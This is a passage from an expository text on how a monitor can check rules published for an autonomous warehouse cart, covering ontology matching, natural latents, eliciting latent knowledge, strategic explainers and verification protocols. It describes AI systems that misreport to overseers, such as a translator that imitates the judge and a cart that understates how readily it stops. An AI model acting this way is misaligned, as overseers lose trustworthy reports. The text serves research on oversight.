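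The simpler alternative is to leave the vocabulary unchanged and publish no prediction for the mixed cells, which make up half of the cart's states with Near and Fast. This may be enough for a vehicle that can wait whenever it gets no prediction. A new term is more useful if the mixed cells are common, if a safety norm applies in them, or if waiting is disruptive. Where a safety norm applies, the term may be justified even if it barely raises overall fidelity.

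Some kinds of terms also take more work to add than others. A monitor that already measures speed and distance can compute WithinStoppingDistance without a new detector. If the policy responds to whether a person is looking at the cart, each monitor needs a camera with a suitable view and a detector that works from that view.

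## Translating the rules into the monitor's vocabulary

So far, the cart and its monitor have used the same ontology. If they come from different manufacturers, each probably has its own, and someone has to translate the cart's rules into the monitor's terms. The two ontologies may name the same thing differently, or use one name for two different things.

### How ontology matching works

Ontology matching finds which terms in two ontologies correspond, for example that the cart's Forklift means the same as the monitor's LiftTruck. Researchers call a set of these correspondences an alignment, a term unrelated to AI alignment.

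A matching program first collects candidate matches by comparing names, often with a dictionary of synonyms. It also compares structure, because two classes probably match if the classes above and below them do. If both ontologies describe some of the same individuals, the program can also compare the members of each class. For example, if one ontology lists 20 vehicles on the site as forklifts and the other lists 19 of the same 20 as lift trucks, the classes probably match, even though their names have no word in common.

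The program then removes correspondences that lead to contradictions. Suppose both ontologies have a class Carrier, but in the cart's ontology it is a kind of vehicle and in the monitor's it is a person who carries loads. If the program matches Carrier with Carrier and Person with Person, every Carrier is both a vehicle and a person. The cart's ontology states that nothing can be both, so a reasoner finds that Carrier can have no members. This doesn't show which of the two correspondences is wrong, so the program usually drops the one with less evidence. The names are identical in both pairs, so the evidence has to come from structure or shared individuals.

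### How accurate matching is

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems every year for two decades. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems. The table shows two of the tasks. In one, systems matched an ontology of human anatomy with one of mouse anatomy. In the other, they matched all 21 pairs of seven ontologies about organizing conferences. Precision is the share of a system's correspondences that are correct, recall is the share of the correct correspondences that it finds, and the F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two.

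| System | Anatomy: precision | Anatomy: recall | Anatomy: F-measure | Conferences: precision | Conferences: recall | Conferences: F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Agent-OM | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| ALIN | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| LogMap | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Identical names only | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

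The best matching systems do very well on anatomy ontologies and much worse on conference ontologies. Warehouse ontologies are probably more like the conference ones, because warehouse developers have no tradition of standard names like the ones anatomists use for most body parts. In the conference task, about a quarter of the pairs with identical names are not correct matches.

A rule with several conditions needs a correct match for each of its terms. If misses are independent, a system with ALIN's recall of 0.68 would find all three matches for a three-term rule about 31% of the time, compared with about 81% for a system with Matcha's recall on anatomy.

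Many systems also leave contradictions in their results. ALIN's correspondences were contradictory for 7 of the 21 conference pairs, Agent-OM's for 8 and Matcha's for 9, but LogMap's for none. On anatomy, only LogMap and three of its variants avoided contradictions.

Language models have helped in some matching tasks. Agent-OM, which relies on them, came second on the anatomy track in its first year, but three other systems did better on the conference track (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, 2025). LogMapLLM, a version of LogMap with a language model, raised precision on the anatomy track from 0.92 to 0.96 with almost no change in recall, though it took 500 seconds instead of 8. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) uses language models in place of the human expert who confirms correspondences, and *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching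 with fine-tuning on synthetic data* (2025) trains them on artificial examples. *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (2026) combines several techniques by voting. Participants are scheduled to present this year's results at a workshop in late October (OAEI, 2026).

Most of these tests only ask which terms mean the same. A monitor often needs other relations, for instance that one term is narrower than another. OAEI first ran a separate track for such relations in 2025, with five systems. The monitor may also need a complex correspondence, which links a term to a combination of terms. For the cart, one would be:

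WithinStoppingDistance = Within1m or (Fast and Within3m)

Systems are still poor at finding complex correspondences. On one set of conference ontologies, Matcha was the only participant and found no correct ones, partly because it combined classes and properties in a way the required format does not allow.

### Two meanings of Near

Suppose the monitor's ontology also has a term Near, but defines it as 3 metres or less instead of 2. A matching program that relies on names will match the two terms with full confidence. The monitor then loads the rule *stop if Near, otherwise go*, which looks unchanged, but applies it with the 3-metre threshold.

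| | Near means 2 m or less | Near means 3 m or less |
|---|---|---|
| States in which the rule and the policy agree | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| The rule gives "stop" but the cart goes | Slow at 2 m | Slow at 2 m, slow at 3 m |
| The rule gives "go" but the cart stops | Fast at 3 m | None |
| Average loss for a vehicle waiting to cross | 12.6 | 25 |

The new threshold changes the prediction in the two states at 3 metres. It corrects the prediction for the fast cart but makes the one for the slow cart wrong, so fidelity stays the same. However, the number of states in which the cart appears to break its rule by driving on rises from one to two. With the losses from the earlier crossing example, 100 for a wrong "stop" and 1 for a wrong "go", the average loss roughly doubles.

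The monitor may therefore report a violation when the cart drives slowly past someone 3 metres away, although the published rule gives "go" there. If the explainer reported a fidelity of 75% and the monitor also measures 75%, the total doesn't reveal the mistake, but separate figures for each predicted action do. The explainer's "stop" and "go" predictions were each right in 3 of 4 states, while the monitor's "stop" predictions are right in 4 of 6 and its "go" predictions in 2 of 2.

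The contradiction check misses this mistake if both ontologies treat Near as a class with no definition, because nothing in them conflicts. If both define Near by a distance, one test state is enough to reveal the mistake. For a person 3 metres away, the monitor's definition makes Near true, and the correspondence carries this over to the cart's Near, which requires a distance of at most 2 metres and so contradicts the test state. This is another reason for the explainer to publish thresholds with the rules.

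Every state that is Near for the cart is also Near for the monitor, but some states are Near only for the monitor. The monitor can still use this one-way relation, because it is safe to replace a term in a rule's condition with a narrower one. The new rule then applies only where the original did. "Not Near" is narrower in the monitor's sense than in the cart's, so the monitor can keep the rule for "go" and apply it at 4 metres, where it is right in both states. The monitor has no term narrower than the cart's Near, so it has to drop the rule for "stop" and gets no prediction in the other six states. If it measures distance, it can compute the cart's Near itself and keep both rules.

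### Letting the agents settle what a term means

The agents can also work out the meaning between themselves, most simply by one teaching the other with examples. The cart sends situations in which Near holds and others in which it doesn't, and the vehicle looks for a term of its own that fits them or trains a new detector. Examples at 1, 2 and 4 metres fit both agents' thresholds for Near, so only an example at 3 metres reveals the difference. If the cart picks from these four distances at random, ten examples will all miss 3 metres about 6% of the time. An agent that knows its own threshold should therefore send examples from just inside and just outside it.

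The agents can also argue about a correspondence. One might support it because the names are identical, and the other might object that the terms cover different situations. Each agent decides how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and they accept a correspondence only if it survives both agents' objections. This helps when neither agent wants to reveal all its data, but it depends on one of them raising the right objection. Both agents know the word Near, so neither has an obvious reason to question that correspondence.

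A third approach is to start with imperfect correspondences and repair them when communication fails, as Euzenat proposes in *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation*. His agents use correspondences to reclassify objects from one ontology to the other. Applied to the cart and a vehicle that is waiting to cross, one round could go like this:

1. The two agents pick a situation that both can observe, such as a person 3 metres ahead of the cart.
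2. The vehicle classifies it in its own ontology as Near, and the correspondence turns this into the cart's Near.
3. The cart compares this with its own classification, which is "not Near", so the communication has failed.
4. The agents change the correspondence to avoid repeating the mistake. They can delete it, or keep only the part that still holds, which is that the cart's Near implies the vehicle's Near.
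5. They continue with another situation.

Euzenat reports that agents playing simple games of this kind effectively repaired the correspondences in randomly generated networks of ontologies. They worked without central control, and each agent knew only its own ontology and its correspondences with others. Early results were about as good as those of algorithms that repair correspondences in advance. However, the agents were simulated, and both agents in a game could classify the object correctly in their own terms. If the vehicle's sensor misjudges the distance, the agents may wrongly change a correct correspondence.

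The agents also repair only the errors they encounter. When all four distances are equally common, the cart and the vehicle discover their disagreement after four rounds on average. If a person is 3 metres away in only 1% of situations, it takes about 100 rounds. On a real site, the first failure could be a collision, so it would be better to play the game on logged or simulated situations before the monitor relies on the rules.

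Agents could instead change their own classes until they agree, but the vehicle may have good reasons for its 3-metre threshold, such as a longer braking distance or a slower sensor. In a talk on *Interaction-based knowledge evolution* (2018), Euzenat asked whether such diversity of knowledge is beneficial and how agents can preserve it. Monitoring requires a correct translation, which the two agents can have while keeping different concepts.

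### When exact translation is possible

If both vocabularies are known, it is easy to check whether the monitor can express one of the cart's terms exactly. It can if and only if none of the monitor's cells contains both states where the term holds and states where it doesn't. With only its own Near, the monitor fails this test, because its cell for "3 metres or less" includes distances at which the cart's Near holds and one at which it doesn't. With a term for each distance, it passes.

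A designer may also want to choose terms that will translate into vocabularies nobody has seen yet. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but explain them with different latents, which are variables that an agent infers instead of observing directly. Temperature is a latent for someone who sees only the motion of molecules. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations. The theorem uses three conditions:

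- *Agreement.* Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation.* Once the value of the latent is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Both agents' latents have to meet this condition.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

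To prove this, suppose Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. It must then determine anything that can be read off from each observation separately, including Alice's latent. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of both choices only if each observation determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

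Consider, for example, a gas at a steady temperature. Any sizeable part of it gives almost the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed motion in one part provides almost no information about a distant part. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and any agent that fully explains how the two parts are related must have equivalent information in its model.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times, and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each batch. The second batch nearly determines the first batch's majority, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

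Let X₁ be the cart's laser reading of a person and X₂ the crossing vehicle's camera reading of the same person. If both sensors are accurate and their small errors are unrelated, the distance is approximately a natural latent. Near is not, because it fails mediation, since two readings that are both within 2 metres still tend to rise and fall together. But either reading determines whether Near holds, so by the first half of the proof, any mediating latent does too. A vehicle that keeps track of distance can therefore always work out the cart's Near. If the four distances are equally likely, a vehicle that keeps only its own Near is left with 0.69 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the cart's. This suggests that designers should share the measured quantity and let each agent apply its own thresholds.

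The theorem leaves out much of what a monitor needs. It guarantees that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents. For many pairs of observations, no natural latent exists. The agents also have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which a cart and a vehicle from different manufacturers may not do. The theorem also concerns agents with explicit probabilistic models, whereas a learned policy only has to choose good actions. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents anyway, because these are compact and don't depend on a single input, but they present this as an intuition, not a result.

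### Translators that learn from a judge

If nobody can write down the correspondences, a developer can train a network to translate. The network reads the cart's internal activations and outputs terms from the monitor's vocabulary, such as Near. A judge, either a person or a program, approves the answers that seem right, and training makes approved answers more likely.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a basic problem with this approach. The report is mainly about AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which makes it a problem of translating between ontologies.

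Suppose the judge watches the site through a ceiling camera. A faithful translator would report whether the cart's network represents a person as near. A second translator would predict what the judge will conclude from the camera picture and report that. As long as everyone is in the camera's view, the two give the same answers and the judge approves both equally. But if someone stands behind a rack, where the cart's laser detects them and the camera doesn't, the faithful translator reports Near, while the second reports that nobody is there, which is what the judge believes. If the training data include such cases, the judge marks the faithful answer as wrong, and training favours the second translator.

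ARC calls the second translator the human simulator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes it as a map that translates the observations correctly but fills in everything else by reasoning as the human would. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of this argument. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. They consider training methods that do not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the judge. If the judge makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally does so by simulating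 the judge.

The first theorem shows only that the wrong translator is possible, not that it is likely. In one of the paper's examples, engineers label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and all the labels are right. A network trained on these labels may learn either to recognize correct code or to predict the engineers' labels, and the labels alone don't determine which. The two differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineers to notice.

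Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- *Give the judge better information.* A second camera behind the rack would expose the wrong answer. This works for each case that someone anticipates, but Friedl and colleagues consider it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever be observable.
- *Prefer simple or fast translators.* This helps if faithful translation is the simpler task. It backfires in the cases that ARC worries about most, where imitating the judge is much simpler and faster.
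- *Reward answers that vary.* A judge who can't see behind the rack would always give the same answer about it, whereas a faithful translator's answers would change with the facts. But in ARC's *ELK prize results*, the counterexample is a translator that uses the network's internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits what the judge can see. Its answers vary without being informative.
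- *Look inside the network.* The theorems cover training that depends only on behaviour, so feedback based on a network's internal workings could escape them. Friedl and colleagues recommend this for future work, and some methods already try to predict a language model's beliefs from its internals.
- *Build systems that are honest by design.* One such proposal is Scientist AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals. Friedl and colleagues argue that their results apply to such systems too.

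None of these is a general solution, and Friedl and colleagues don't offer one. They also assume that the judge and the agent use the same variables, so their theorems don't address the mismatch between ontologies. Without this assumption, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

The problem is less severe for many of the terms a monitor needs. A simulator contains the true position of every person, including the one behind the rack, so an operator can train and test a translator for Near without relying on what a judge can see. The translator may still fail in situations that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Terms about the agent itself are harder, because the simulator has no true value for, say, whether the cart "expects the person to step aside".

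## Checking rules from an explainer with its own interests

A translator trained on a judge's approval can mislead without anyone intending it. An explainer may also have a reason to mislead, or at least to choose the most flattering of several accurate descriptions.

### What each explainer stands to gain

The operator usually wants to be allowed to run the cart with few forced stops, so it benefits from rules that make the cart look careful. When dealing with a customer who pays for fast deliveries, it may prefer rules that make the cart look quick. It may also want to keep the network secret, which gives it a respectable reason to refuse tests.

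If the cart's own software writes the rules, its incentives depend on what its training rewarded. A cart rewarded for short trips could shorten them by understating how readily it stops, because other vehicles would then give way to it. The operator can prefer the opposite error.

The monitor has the least reason to distort the rules, since it relies on them for its own predictions. But it often has only traces to extract them from. Its designers may also be biased. If they would be blamed for a collision but not for a delay, they will prefer rules that rarely predict a stop. A paid auditor wants the next contract, which favours a mild report when the operator is paying, although an auditor known for mild reports may lose the trust that makes its work worth buying.

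### Three rules with the same fidelity

An explainer can favour its own side without publishing anything false. Suppose the vocabulary describes only distance, and the operator can choose between three stopping rules, each followed by "otherwise go". The table compares these rules with the cart's policy and with the site norm that no vehicle may move while a person is within 2 metres. It also compares them by the losses of the vehicle waiting to cross, which are 100 for a wrong "stop" and 1 for a wrong "go".

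| The cart stops if a person is | Agreement with the policy | Rule gives "stop", cart goes | Rule gives "go", cart stops | Does the rule satisfy the norm? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| within 1 m | 6 of 8 | None | Fast at 2 m, fast at 3 m | No | 0.25 |
| within 2 m | 6 of 8 | Slow at 2 m | Fast at 3 m | Yes | 12.6 |
| within 3 m | 6 of 8 | Slow at 2 m, slow at 3 m | None | Yes | 25 |

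All three rules reach the best fidelity this vocabulary allows, but each describes a more cautious cart than the one before. An operator that wants to look careful will publish the third and can truthfully report a fidelity of 75%. That rule is the worst of the three for the waiting vehicle. It also leaves out that the cart breaks the norm when it is slow and a person is 2 metres away.

The operator can also inflate the agreement rate through the choice of test states. If people stand only 1 or 4 metres ahead in those states, all three rules agree with the policy every time, and the operator can report 100% agreement.

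Deliberate deception is possible too: Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, cite several experiments that produced faithful-looking explanations concealing a model's conduct.

### The case against explanations from an opponent

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that such explanations cannot be trusted. It distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining to an applicant why it refused a loan. The bank knows the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has no incentive to give real insight.

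Bordt and colleagues mainly argue that explanations made after the fact are ambiguous. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the data for comparison. The researchers applied four common methods to one prediction about one person and got four different accounts of which features mattered. On a credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different changes per person that would have altered the decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed in 94% of their predictions, but the explanations differed even for a case in which they agreed. A provider can therefore pick whichever explanation suits it, and nobody can show that another one is more correct.

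They add that an examiner needs to query the model to check explanations. They argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

The first part of this argument applies less to rule sets than to the explanations that Bordt and colleagues examined, which each concern a single decision. "Your low income mattered" gives no definite prediction about the next applicant, whereas a rule set with a default gives an action for every state and can turn out to be wrong. High fidelity also limits how much rule sets can differ. If two rule sets each disagree with the policy in at most a share ε of states, they disagree with each other in at most 2ε. Two rule sets with 99% fidelity can differ in at most 2% of states. At 75% fidelity the limit is 50%, and the rules for 1 metre and 3 metres reach this limit, differing in four of the eight states. With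 an added term for speed, the operator could publish rules that match the policy everywhere, and any two such rule sets would make the same predictions.

Like any overall figure, the limit is less reassuring for a norm that applies only in rare states. It also doesn't identify causes, so an operator could still choose between a rule about people and a rule about yellow vests.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a second reason to treat rule sets differently. In its setup, an auditor sees a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and a local explanation, meaning a simple rule and the region around the case where the rule should hold. The auditor can test a rule only if other sampled cases fall in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditing needs more data as the regions get smaller, and that it is possible when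 they are reasonably large. In models with many inputs, the regions are often exponentially small. If an explanation covers a millionth of all cases, the auditor needs about a million more cases to see another that it covers. A rule such as "stop if within 3 metres" covers six of the cart's eight states, so almost any observation tests it or its default. They stress that passing such a test is necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an explanation can fit well and still mislead in some targeted way.

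Explanations are not redundant for a monitor at a crossing, because it has to predict the cart's next move, often without being able to query the network at that moment. Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (2022) found that the worst-case reduction depended heavily on the type of explanation, but in experiments all the types it tested significantly reduced the number of queries on average. However, it leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work, and those are what a suspicious monitor worries about. Bordt and colleagues are therefore right that the monitor should start by testing the cart's decisions itself, and use the published rules as claims to test.

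### Asking about the point of conflict

The monitor can also influence which rules it gets. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a regulator who oversees a lender's credit-scoring model but can understand only a simple summary of it. They show that when the regulator and the lender want different things, the summary should focus on the features where their interests diverge. Most explanation tools try to preserve as much information as possible about the model's average behaviour, which is generally inefficient in this situation.

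They tested this on credit data, with a scoring model that used over 500 features and was trained on data from more than 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator constrained the model through a summary of its average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. With a summary aimed at differences between groups, it fell almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple, fully readable model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

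Fidelity over all states measures average behaviour, so rules chosen to maximize it resemble the first kind of summary. A monitor that cares about the site norm should ask for something narrower, such as every situation in which the cart moves with a person within 2 metres. The correct answer is "when it is slow and the person is 2 metres away", which none of the three rules contains. Asking a narrower question works only if the monitor knows where the interests conflict. It may guess that the operator wants the cart to look careful but miss that the operator also wants to hide how often the camera fails.

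### How much an uncheckable report can convey

Economic theory gives an idea of how much the monitor can still learn when it cannot check anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. Economists call such reports cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them.

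Suppose a number ω between 0 and 1 measures how careful the cart is, with every value equally likely. The operator knows ω, and the monitor forms an estimate a from the operator's report. The monitor's loss is (a − ω)² and the operator's is (a − ω − b)², so the operator does best when the estimate is too high by b, the operator's bias. Both sides know b. If the monitor took exact figures at face value, every operator would add b to the true value. The monitor would learn to subtract b, which would give operators a reason to add more, so exact reporting cannot last.

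Sobel and Crawford prove that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which interval contains ω. The monitor's best estimate is then the middle of that interval. An operator whose ω lies exactly on the boundary t between two intervals must find both reports equally good, so its preferred estimate t + b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the intervals have lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the midpoints are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2, which gives

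ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each interval is thus 4b longer than the one before it. Since the N intervals together fill the range from 0 to 1, the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. This is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1, and the largest whole number N that satisfies this is the most reports the operator can usefully distinguish.

For b = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so N is 3. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the cut points as i/N + 2bi(i − N), which are 0.133 and 0.467 here. The operator can convey that the cart is careless (below 0.133), moderate, or careful (above 0.467). The most flattering report, "careful", is the least informative because it covers more than half the scale.

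As the bias b grows, the number of possible reports falls one at a time. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives thresholds of the form 1/(2N(N + 1)). Three reports are possible only while b is below 1/12, and two only while it is below 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, no report is informative, and the monitor should keep its prior estimate of 0.5 whatever the operator claims.

Language models do not yet behave as this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role and stated the payoffs in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means that the messages reveal the state completely, the most informative equilibrium at b = 0.12 scores 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. They typically announced ω + b, so a receiver who knows b can subtract it to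 recover the state. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, so at least some of them can play strategically when prompted. A monitor would be unwise to count on messages this revealing, especially if later training rewards the sender for its own payoff. The operator may also edit what the model writes, and need not reveal as much as these models did.

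### When silence counts against the explainer

Rules differ from cheap talk because the monitor can check some of them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the cheap-talk literature with a line of work begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In that setting, the receiver can learn something from the sender's silence.

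Suppose five operators have carts whose rules are right in 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the states that a norm covers, and each can prove its own figure. If all stay silent, the monitor assumes the average, 80%, for each. The operators with 90% and 100% therefore gain by proving their figures. The average among the silent is then 70%, so the operator with 80% gains by proving its figure too. That lowers the average to 65%, and the operator with 70% does the same. Only the operator with 60% has nothing to gain, so the monitor can tell from its silence that it is the worst.

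This reasoning fails if the monitor cannot tell whether the operator has anything to disclose. Suppose half of all operators never tested their rules. Silence may then mean only that an operator has no result to report. The average among silent operators is about 76%, so operators with 60% or 70% do better by saying nothing. A monitor can restore the pressure to disclose by requiring the test, because operators can then no longer claim to have no result.

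Even an operator with good rules may also refuse to disclose a figure if proving it would expose the network to competitors. The argument depends on everyone knowing whether a higher or lower figure looks better. An operator that wants to look careful to the monitor and quick to its customers may stay silent because any figure would displease one of them. The monitor also has to notice that a figure is missing. An operator that reports overall fidelity but omits fidelity in the norm's states may not seem to be withholding anything, so the monitor should specify the required figures in advance and treat any missing figure as unfavorable.

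Even a true reason may turn out to be insufficient when more facts are disclosed. "The cart stopped because a person was within 3 metres" seems sufficient if the log omits speed, but it fails once we learn that a slow cart drives on at that distance. "Because a person was within 1 metre" holds whether the cart is slow or fast. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (2026) studies how hard it is to check that a reason will hold whatever facts emerge later. It covers only exact explanations of symbolic models, so its results would apply to an extracted tree but not to the network it was extracted from.

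### Tests that the monitor chooses

The monitor's simplest safeguard is to choose the test states itself and compare the cart's actions with the published rules. The tests should include states where the norm applies and states where a slightly different rule would predict a different action. For the 3-metre rule, testing a slow cart with a person at 2 metres and at 3 metres reveals both errors. The operator should not learn the states beforehand, and the tests should use the cart in service, because results from another machine or an older network may not apply to it.

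Like any fidelity figure, the result holds only for the kind of states the monitor samples, and its precision depends on the number of checks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reviews other objections to audits that rely on queries alone. For example, such audits make it hard to understand a system as a whole or to study its components separately, and they don't show how to fix a fault. The paper notes that access to weights or source code allows a deeper audit, but its focus is how much an auditor can achieve without it.

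### Committing to the rules first

A test is also weaker if the operator sees the test states before choosing which rule set to publish. Suppose an operator has 20 rule sets, each wrong in 10% of states, and their errors are independent. Any given rule set has about a 12% chance of passing a test of 20 random states without an error. An operator that sees the states first has about a 93% chance of finding at least one that passes.

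A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The operator publishes a short string computed from the rules. The string reveals nothing about them, but the operator cannot later produce different rules that match it. After the monitor has fixed its test states, the operator reveals the rules and the monitor checks them against the string. If the rules aren't secret, publishing them with a date is enough.

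A commitment proves only that the rules did not change after it was made. The operator can still choose which rules to commit to, and can pick the 3-metre rule because it looks the most careful. A commitment to the network's weights is also useful because it ties all later answers to one network, but it doesn't by itself prove that the cart is running that network.

### Competing explainers

It is harder for an operator to select a rule that suits its interests before the commitment if someone with the opposite interest also publishes rules. Suppose the operator publishes the 3-metre rule, and a rival manufacturer or a safety representative publishes the 1-metre rule. The two rules agree when the person is 1 or 4 metres away and disagree in the four states in between. When the cart is run in those four states, it goes in the two where it is slow and stops in the two where it is fast. Each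 rule is right in two of the four states, and the results show that both rules left out speed.

The monitor can therefore concentrate its tests on states where the two rule sets disagree. With only two possible actions, exactly one rule set is right in each of these states, so testing them is enough to show which has the higher fidelity. The critic has a reason to look for cases where the operator's rules are wrong, so the monitor doesn't have to come up with them itself.

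But both explainers can be wrong in the same way. If they learned from the same log, both may lack information about a situation missing from it, and their agreement is then no evidence about that situation. The method also fails if they collude, or if the critic cannot query the network and has to rely on traces the operator selected. The critic may also exaggerate faults, but an accusation about a specific state is easy to test.

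### Interactive proofs

A monitor sometimes lacks the computing power to check a claim in full. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier check such a claim by questioning a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A good protocol has *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and *soundness*, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

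A simple, related protocol would suit a large log. Suppose the operator claims a certain fidelity over a million recorded states, and an auditor may run the network only 300 times. The operator first commits to a list of all million network outputs. The auditor then picks 300 entries at random and recomputes them. If more than 1% of the entries are false, the auditor has less than a 5% chance of missing them all. The auditor can compute the fidelity from the list without running the network again.

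Full interactive proofs are better at catching a single false step, because their questions link the parts of a computation so that one error will probably produce a contradiction. But they require the computation in algebraic form, which takes a lot of computing for a large network. They also prove only the exact statement being checked. A proof that "the rules agree with the network on these million states" doesn't show that the operator chose the states fairly or that the rules use the terms as the monitor does.

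### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to learned explanations. Arthur, a classifier, has to identify the class of an input from a small part of it, called a feature. Merlin selects features that help Arthur answer correctly. Morgana, an adversary, selects features from the same input to make him give the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who sent a feature and may answer "don't know".

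Morgana's role is to stop Merlin and Arthur from using a private code. Suppose pictures of boats and of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could always send a piece of sea for a boat and a piece of sky for an island, and Arthur would learn to classify perfectly, although neither feature is informative about the class. Morgana can make Arthur mistake a boat for an island by sending sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send a feature that distinguishes the two classes, such as a sail.

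For the cart, the classes would be "stop" and "go", and the features would be sets of terms that hold in a state. If Arthur answers "stop" whenever he receives Within3m, Merlin can convince him in all four states where the cart stops. But Morgana can send the same term when the cart is slow and a person is 2 metres away, and Arthur will wrongly answer "stop". To be safe, he has to answer "stop" only when he receives either Within1m or the pair Fast and Within3m, which are exactly the conditions under which the cart stops.

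Wäldchen and colleagues measure the quality of Merlin's features by their precision, the probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. They prove that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

Here ε_c is the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and ε_s is the share for which Morgana gets the wrong class from him, each taken for the class where it is higher. B measures how unequal the classes are in size. An auditor can measure these three quantities on test data. The other two are assumptions:

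- α compares Morgana's success at finding Merlin's features with Merlin's own. An auditor whose Morgana is much weaker than the operator's Merlin may fail to find the features that would fool Arthur, and so report a soundness that isn't there.
- κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, is large if the features are spread over many inputs in one class but crowded into a few in the other.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of all six pieces of fruit. The second class has six pictures of one piece of fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Each fish or piece of fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. Yet treating fish as a sign of the first class and fruit as a sign of the second fails in just two of the 14 pictures.

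If α and B are 1, ε_c is 0.05 and ε_s is 0.01, the guaranteed precision is 94% for κ = 1 and 85% for κ = 10. For κ = 100 it drops to 44%, which is worse than guessing between two equally common actions. Nobody can yet confirm that a real dataset has a small κ. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it computationally hard to exploit a large κ. In their tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the bound they calculated.

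They also tried to make the system select people by sex, using census data, while keeping that feature out of Merlin's messages. When they required soundness of at least 90%, the system either revealed the feature or stopped discriminating, and its accuracy fell to about chance in the latter case. But they had first removed marital status and relationship from the data, because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could use them to convey it. The method therefore guarantees that a feature is informative, but not that it caused the decision.

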